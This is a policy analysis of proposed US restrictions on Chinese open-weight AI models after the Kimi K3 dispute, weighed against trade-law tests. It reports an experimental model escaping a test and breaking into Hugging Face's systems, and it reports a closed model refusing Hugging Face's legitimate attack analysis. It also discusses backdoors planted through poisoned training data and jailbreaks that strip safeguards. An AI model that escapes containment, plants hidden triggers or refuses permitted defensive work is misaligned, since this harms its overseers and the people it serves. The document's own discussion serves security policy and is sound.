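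Courts are more independent, and a company can usually go to one without persuading its government to sue. They can also act quickly. In January 2021 the US Defense Department listed the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi as a company with military ties, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. A federal judge found the evidence too weak and suspended the decision in March. In 2025, however, judges rejected challenges by the Chinese firms Hesai and DJI to their inclusion on a similar list.

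Governments can keep courts from reviewing the most sensitive decisions. American law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual form of judicial review, which would have made the order against Fable 5 hard to challenge. Ministers may argue that judges should not second-guess intelligence. Legislators who want to help domestic developers have even less reason to pass a law that would expose that aim. They might still accept one if other countries gave their developers the same protection.

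### A neutral testing agency

Just Security would ideally have a neutral international agency do the testing and produce assessments that every government would respect. It suggested using the US-China talks planned for September 2026 to invite China to help build the agency. Such an agency could run common tests without setting common limits, and could supply WTO panels with the independent experts they lack.

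Both governments would have reasons to refuse. The agency's staff would need to see how the most capable models fail, and either side might fear that the other would use this knowledge to build weapons or copy the technology. According to Just Security, China might object to American testing in particular, though it already makes foreign developers submit their models to its own regulator. A government that benefits from vague warnings about foreign AI would also lose some of that benefit if a respected agency found a foreign model no more dangerous than a domestic one.

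The agency could begin with open-weight models, since it could download and test them without anyone's permission. But many of the strongest open models are Chinese, while the leading American developers keep their best models closed. An agency that tested only what it could download would therefore report many weaknesses in Chinese models and few in American ones, and a government could misuse those results as evidence that Chinese models were more dangerous.

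## A worked example: restricting Chinese open-weight models

When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable American models. Within a week, senior American officials were accusing Moonshot of theft and discussing how to restrict Chinese models. Their arguments mixed safety with intellectual property and competition, so anyone applying the tests to a restriction has to separate these reasons first.

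### Calls for a ban before Kimi K3

American calls to ban Chinese models began in early 2025, after DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. That March, OpenAI responded to a government request for ideas on AI policy. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, OpenAI proposed banning Chinese models that endangered users' privacy or security, and it counted intellectual property theft among the security risks. Senator Josh Hawley went further, with a bill to ban all AI developed in China.

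OpenAI's filing argued that the Chinese government could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, and could demand its users' data. The Internet Governance Project, an internet policy research group, called the proposal protectionist. It pointed out that OpenAI had conflated DeepSeek's model, which anyone can download and modify, with its app, which operates from China.

Officials also considered restrictions. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect have cut off American access without a licence. It also drafted rules against Chinese open models using its powers over technology supply chains. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security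 and accepted liability for breaches, and two security offices considered a public warning. Other officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all of these plans.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" (full statement in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026)). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Kratsios acknowledged that it is common and often legitimate, but objected to large-scale, covert copying of American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations.

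Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by Just Security, thought Fable 5 had probably come out too late to matter. The dates support him, since Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before K3, and a US government order kept Fable 5 offline for about half of that time. Moonshot could still have used it in a late stage of training. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the accusation lacked evidence and was a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models (translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*).

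Officials revived the ideas of 2025 and added others, including an emergency declaration to restrict transactions involving Chinese models and a ban on their use in government systems. American companies objected. The Atlantic Council describes a letter of 22 July signed by the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies. The signatories cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products, and warned that a ban would entrench incumbents. Just Security reports that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined the appeal, so OpenAI was opposing a restriction much like the one it had requested in 2025.

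Anthropic did not sign. It opposed a blanket ban on open-weight models but wanted policies to stop distillation by companies based in "an authoritarian state seeking to overtake the US at the frontier". It also supported safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Critics noted that the distillation proposal would mainly hurt Anthropic's cheapest competitors. David Sacks, the White House adviser, had already accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. The signatories also had commercial interests, since many build products on free models or sell the computing power that runs them.

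### What the government had done by December

The AI framework that the White House settled in August did not restrict Chinese models. It lets developers submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. American developers of closed models therefore faced more official scrutiny than Moonshot did, the opposite of what a protectionist government would want.

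Congress focused on government use. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals from October. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese companies, or models substantially derived from them. Neither was law in mid-October. Virginia, Texas and New York already had state-level bans.

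On 18 November a Reuters report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, said officials had so far not restricted or punished Chinese AI companies. They were discussing whether to make American firms disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models. The government had instead acted on chips, through the November rule on remote access.

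Two days later the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the CCP published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. It compared the models to Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The report's recommendations included building an American alternative, finding out which models companies run, and penalising illicit distillation.

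### When origin is a risk

In *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, Fedasiuk (2026) makes one of the fullest safety cases for treating Chinese origin as a risk, although he opposes a general ban. Some of the dangers he describes disappear when a user runs the weights on a machine the developer cannot access.

| Risk | App or service running in China | Weights on the user's own or American servers |
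|---|---|---|
| Chinese authorities obtain users' data | Applies | Mostly disappears |
| The model contains a hidden backdoor | Applies | Applies |
| The model helps criminals | Applies | Applies, and users can remove the safeguards |
| The developer changes or withdraws the model | Applies | Applies only to future versions |

China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work", which is a strong reason for concern about hosted services. Some American developers build products that send each request to DeepSeek's servers, and a single request to its V3 model can contain up to 100,000 words of code, documents and earlier conversation. The Internet Governance Project answered that no major breach of American security attributed to China had relied on Chinese-owned apps or equipment. That was a reasonable point about likelihood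 in 2025, but it is weak evidence that a company can safely send its source code to a Chinese server every day.

The same law gives the authorities no way to collect data that the developer never receives. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The House committees that investigated Airbnb accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Software around the model could still leak data, but the user can inspect and restrict that software much more easily than the weights.

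A backdoor is harder to rule out. It is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Fedasiuk cites research in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one in a model with 13 billion parameters. A backdoored model can pass ordinary safety tests because the testers do not know the trigger. A Chinese developer under orders could put a backdoor into the weights before publishing them, and it would still work when the model ran on an American server.

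How much harm a compromised model could do depends on what it is allowed to do. A model that only summarises complaints for a human reader can do little damage. A coding agent with access to a company's software and the internet could insert a security flaw or send files out. Fedasiuk also accepts that AI models in general are hard to audit, and an outsider could poison an American model's training data too. The added risk with a Chinese model is that the Chinese government has the power to order its developer to tamper with it. Fedasiuk gives no example of a Chinese developer that has done so.

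Weak safeguards are easier to document. Besides the CAISI tests of DeepSeek, Fedasiuk cites Cisco, whose testers in early 2025 got DeepSeek's R1 to comply with every harmful prompt they tried. But safeguards vary from model to model, and users can remove them from any open-weight model, American or Chinese. The House committees say that removing them from the newest open model by Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

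The committees also describe a series of breaches at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that Chinese models help criminals, but forbidding the banks to use DeepSeek would not have protected them, because the attacker was the one using it.

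The committees' other main worry is dependence. DoorDash told them it might need six months to replace one Chinese model inside a larger system, though it could replace most of the others more easily. Some newer licences make large commercial users negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. However, a company can keep running a model it has already downloaded, so the main danger is falling behind. That would hurt the company and perhaps the economy, but dependence is a safety reason for restrictions only where, for example, a hospital or a power grid could not operate without updates.

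### The complaint about copying

The accusation that Moonshot copied Fable 5 can't support an AI safety restriction, even if it is true. K3 would be no more dangerous to its users than an identical model that Moonshot had built without copying. A ban based on copying would also miss a dangerous model trained without the outputs of American models.

Trade law also treats copying separately from safety. GATT Article XX has one exception for protecting life and health and another for enforcing certain laws, including those on patents, trademarks and copyrights. In the United States, a company can complain about stolen trade secrets to the International Trade Commission, which can block infringing imports. Just Security argues that using national security powers for this purpose would abuse them.

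Distillation is indirectly connected to safety because it may let a developer acquire dangerous abilities sooner and without the original developer's safeguards. But the evidence that matters is what the new model can do, and evaluators can measure that without knowing where its abilities came from.

Developers can also use milder measures to prevent copying. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic said new technical defences had cut by 90 to 99 percent the amount of its models' reasoning that others could extract. It had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. The defences cost Anthropic some revenue and can disrupt legitimate customers, but they target the copying itself and don't affect Airbnb's use of Qwen.

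### Three measures under the tests

The tests give different results for the three restrictions below. The first bans using, hosting or selling any Chinese AI model in the United States, as Hawley's bill would. The second bars federal employees from using Chinese AI on government devices. The third, which does not currently exist, would require every model above a set capability level, from any country, to pass a safety evaluation before American companies could host or sell it.

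The analysis below relies entirely on analogy. No tribunal has ruled on a restriction of an AI model, and the SPS rules on evidence and consistency do not legally apply to such restrictions.

| | Ban on all Chinese models | Ban on government devices | Testing above a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Good for data sent to China, varies by model for safeguards, little on the likelihood of backdoors | Good for services running in China, thin for weights on government servers | Good for hacking ability, weak for misalignment |
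| Comparators | American open-weight models, and software from other Chinese companies | Services from other states that pose a similar threat | Every model above the threshold |
| Discrimination | Open | Open, but the exceptions for government purchasing probably cover most of it | None on paper, possible in practice |
| Milder alternatives | Hosting in the United States, screening by hosts, limits on sensitive uses | A list of approved models on isolated government servers | Voluntary testing, accepting foreign test results |
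| Likely result | Fails | Passes for services running in China, close for local weights | Passes if officials apply it evenly |

### The general ban

The ban's main weakness on evidence is its breadth. It would treat K3 the same as a small translation model or a chatbot hosted in Shanghai. Findings about data transfers concern the hosted chatbot, and findings about safeguards concern the particular models tested. The EU's evidence in the hormones case was too general in the same way.

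If the government fears that criminals will strip out a model's safeguards, it should also worry about American open-weight models, such as Beam, which the start-up Reflection AI released in October. The government could answer that the Chinese models are more capable, and the House committees do say that American developers lack a competitive open alternative. But that would be a reason to set a capability threshold, not to ban a weak Chinese model while permitting a stronger American one.

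The ban would do little to prevent misuse. Fedasiuk points out that DeepSeek and Qwen are available from dozens of sites and calls a prohibition unenforceable. Criminals would ignore it, so it would restrict only law-abiding companies. It could even reduce security. In July, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models. Hugging Face asked an American closed model to help analyse the attack, but the model refused because the questions looked like hacking. Hugging Face then used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

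The best argument for the ban is the risk of backdoors. Against this risk, the ban protects the same people who obey it, and the government may choose to accept no risk from models that Chinese authorities could have tampered with. Tests can miss a backdoor, so only a ban would eliminate the risk. The discrimination against China would also be related to the ban's aim, because a French developer is not subject to Chinese orders. The government could therefore argue that conditions in China and France differ in the chapeau's sense.

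Even so, the ban would probably fail. Under the salmon ruling, a government that chooses zero risk must still show that the risk exists and say how likely it is. The United States could reply that nobody can yet detect backdoors well enough for such an assessment, and rely by analogy on the rules for provisional measures. It would then need some positive evidence, a research programme and a date for review, none of which is part of an unqualified permanent ban. It would also have to be about as strict with other Chinese software that companies install on sensitive systems and update regularly.

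It is less clear that the ban would be protectionist. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so a ban would cost those developers little revenue from users like them. It would mostly move money from American users of free models to American developers of closed ones, which fits Sacks's accusation against the latter.

A government could instead invoke the security exceptions, but it would have to either explain how a model used to answer holiday guests' questions supplies a military establishment or identify an emergency close to war.

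### Government devices

A ban that covers only government devices is much easier to defend. If officials put confidential files into an app that runs in China, the data leaves the country and Chinese law applies to the company that receives it. The government can show this without estimating how likely a rare event is. Most officials will follow the rule, and the Chinese developer loses few sales. The Cato Institute, which opposes a general ban, supports a narrow one for sensitive federal data.

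The exceptions for government purchasing cover goods and services that public bodies buy, so a complainant could argue that they do not apply when an employee downloads a free app. But a tribunal would probably be reluctant to treat a government's rule about how its own staff use its machines as regulation of the market. If it did, the government could still defend the rule as necessary.

The borderline case is a Chinese model that an agency runs on its own isolated servers. No data goes to China, so the case for a ban rests on the risk of backdoors. The government could instead approve particular models after testing and keep them away from the internet and classified work. Whether that is enough depends on how much risk the government accepts. It could reasonably accept almost none for intelligence files, but the same caution would be hard to explain for a library catalogue unless it applied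 to all foreign software. The ban is probably justified even for isolated servers, mainly because it harms foreign developers so little.

The October bills reach further than this. Under the FIREWALL Act, an American company could lose federal customers because its product contains a Chinese model, even one that runs entirely in the United States. The Senate text also covers models derived from Chinese ones, including by distillation. Without such a clause, a vendor could rename a Chinese model and sell it. But if China's Commerce Ministry is right that American companies have distilled Chinese models, the clause could also cover American models. In that case, the government would need evidence that a backdoor survives distillation. The FIREWALL Act makes limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

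### Testing every capable model

The third measure follows the risk most closely, because a model would pass or fail based on how dangerous it is, whether it is American or Chinese. The evaluations of K3 and GLM-5.2 show that officials can test Chinese models, at least for hacking ability. The measure also sets a quality condition, which would be judged less strictly than a prohibition under the reasoning in the online betting case.

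Voluntary testing is a milder alternative, and the White House has already chosen it for closed models. It works for companies that want good relations with the American government, but a source familiar with the discussions told Axios that "China doesn't care about that". A developer that expects to fail has even less reason to volunteer, so a requirement can cover developers that would otherwise stay out.

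The procedure could reintroduce discrimination. If only the developer may submit a model, a Chinese company that publishes its weights for free has little reason to apply, and its model stays off American servers without failing a test. China's 2024 guidance on underlying models had the same defect. The American rule could avoid it by letting any host submit a model, or by having officials test popular open models themselves. It would also need equal waiting times for American and Chinese models, because a model may be out of date after a few months.

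The choice of test also matters. Fedasiuk proposes requiring models on American cloud platforms to meet minimum scores on tests of jailbreak resistance, and expects this to exclude many Chinese models. That effect alone would not make the rule protectionist. The question in the clove cigarette dispute was whether the health aim explained the difference in treatment, and resistance to misuse is a real difference between models. But a regulator who chose a benchmark because Chinese models fail it would repeat the problem of the suspicious threshold. It would help to check whether American open-weight models had to meet the same score, and what happened to those that failed.

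Like the ban, testing cannot take a model away from criminals once its developer has published the weights, though a failed test can keep the model off American clouds. The government should therefore claim only that the rule makes misuse less convenient and warns businesses about what they are installing, not that it stops misuse. The rule would also do much less harm to trade than a ban.

### Facts that would change the results

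If researchers found a deliberate backdoor in one Chinese model, the government would have good grounds to ban that model at once and to suspend the developer's other models while it investigated. A ban on all Chinese models would still need evidence that other developers had done the same, or that Chinese authorities had ordered it. Proof of such an order would strengthen the case for a general ban more than the backdoor itself, because the order could apply to every developer. It would also justify the ban for government servers, which was otherwise a close decision. The backdoor would make the testing rule look weaker, since a model with a hidden trigger might have passed the tests.

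A Chinese model that matched the strongest American ones in cyberattack tests would have a different effect. The House committees say this has already partly happened. They say an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so this is evidence that Chinese models are slightly behind the strongest American ones rather than equal to them.

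Full parity would make the risk much more serious and strengthen the case for mandatory testing. Officials, who restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, could also say they were treating an equally capable Chinese model the same way. But parity would do little to justify the general ban. The danger would come from the model's abilities and open weights, so an American model with both would need the same treatment. The ban would also leave foreign attackers with their copies.

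If an American company offered a Chinese model on servers that the government controlled, and researchers developed a reliable way to detect backdoors, completely banning such models from government devices would be hard to justify for routine work. The ban on apps running in China would be unaffected.

How the testing rule worked in its first year would be decisive. If Chinese models waited ten months for a result and American ones waited two, or if officials excused an American model that had failed, the rule would start to look like protectionism, however neutral its wording. Keeping an American model off the market because it failed would be strong evidence of good faith.
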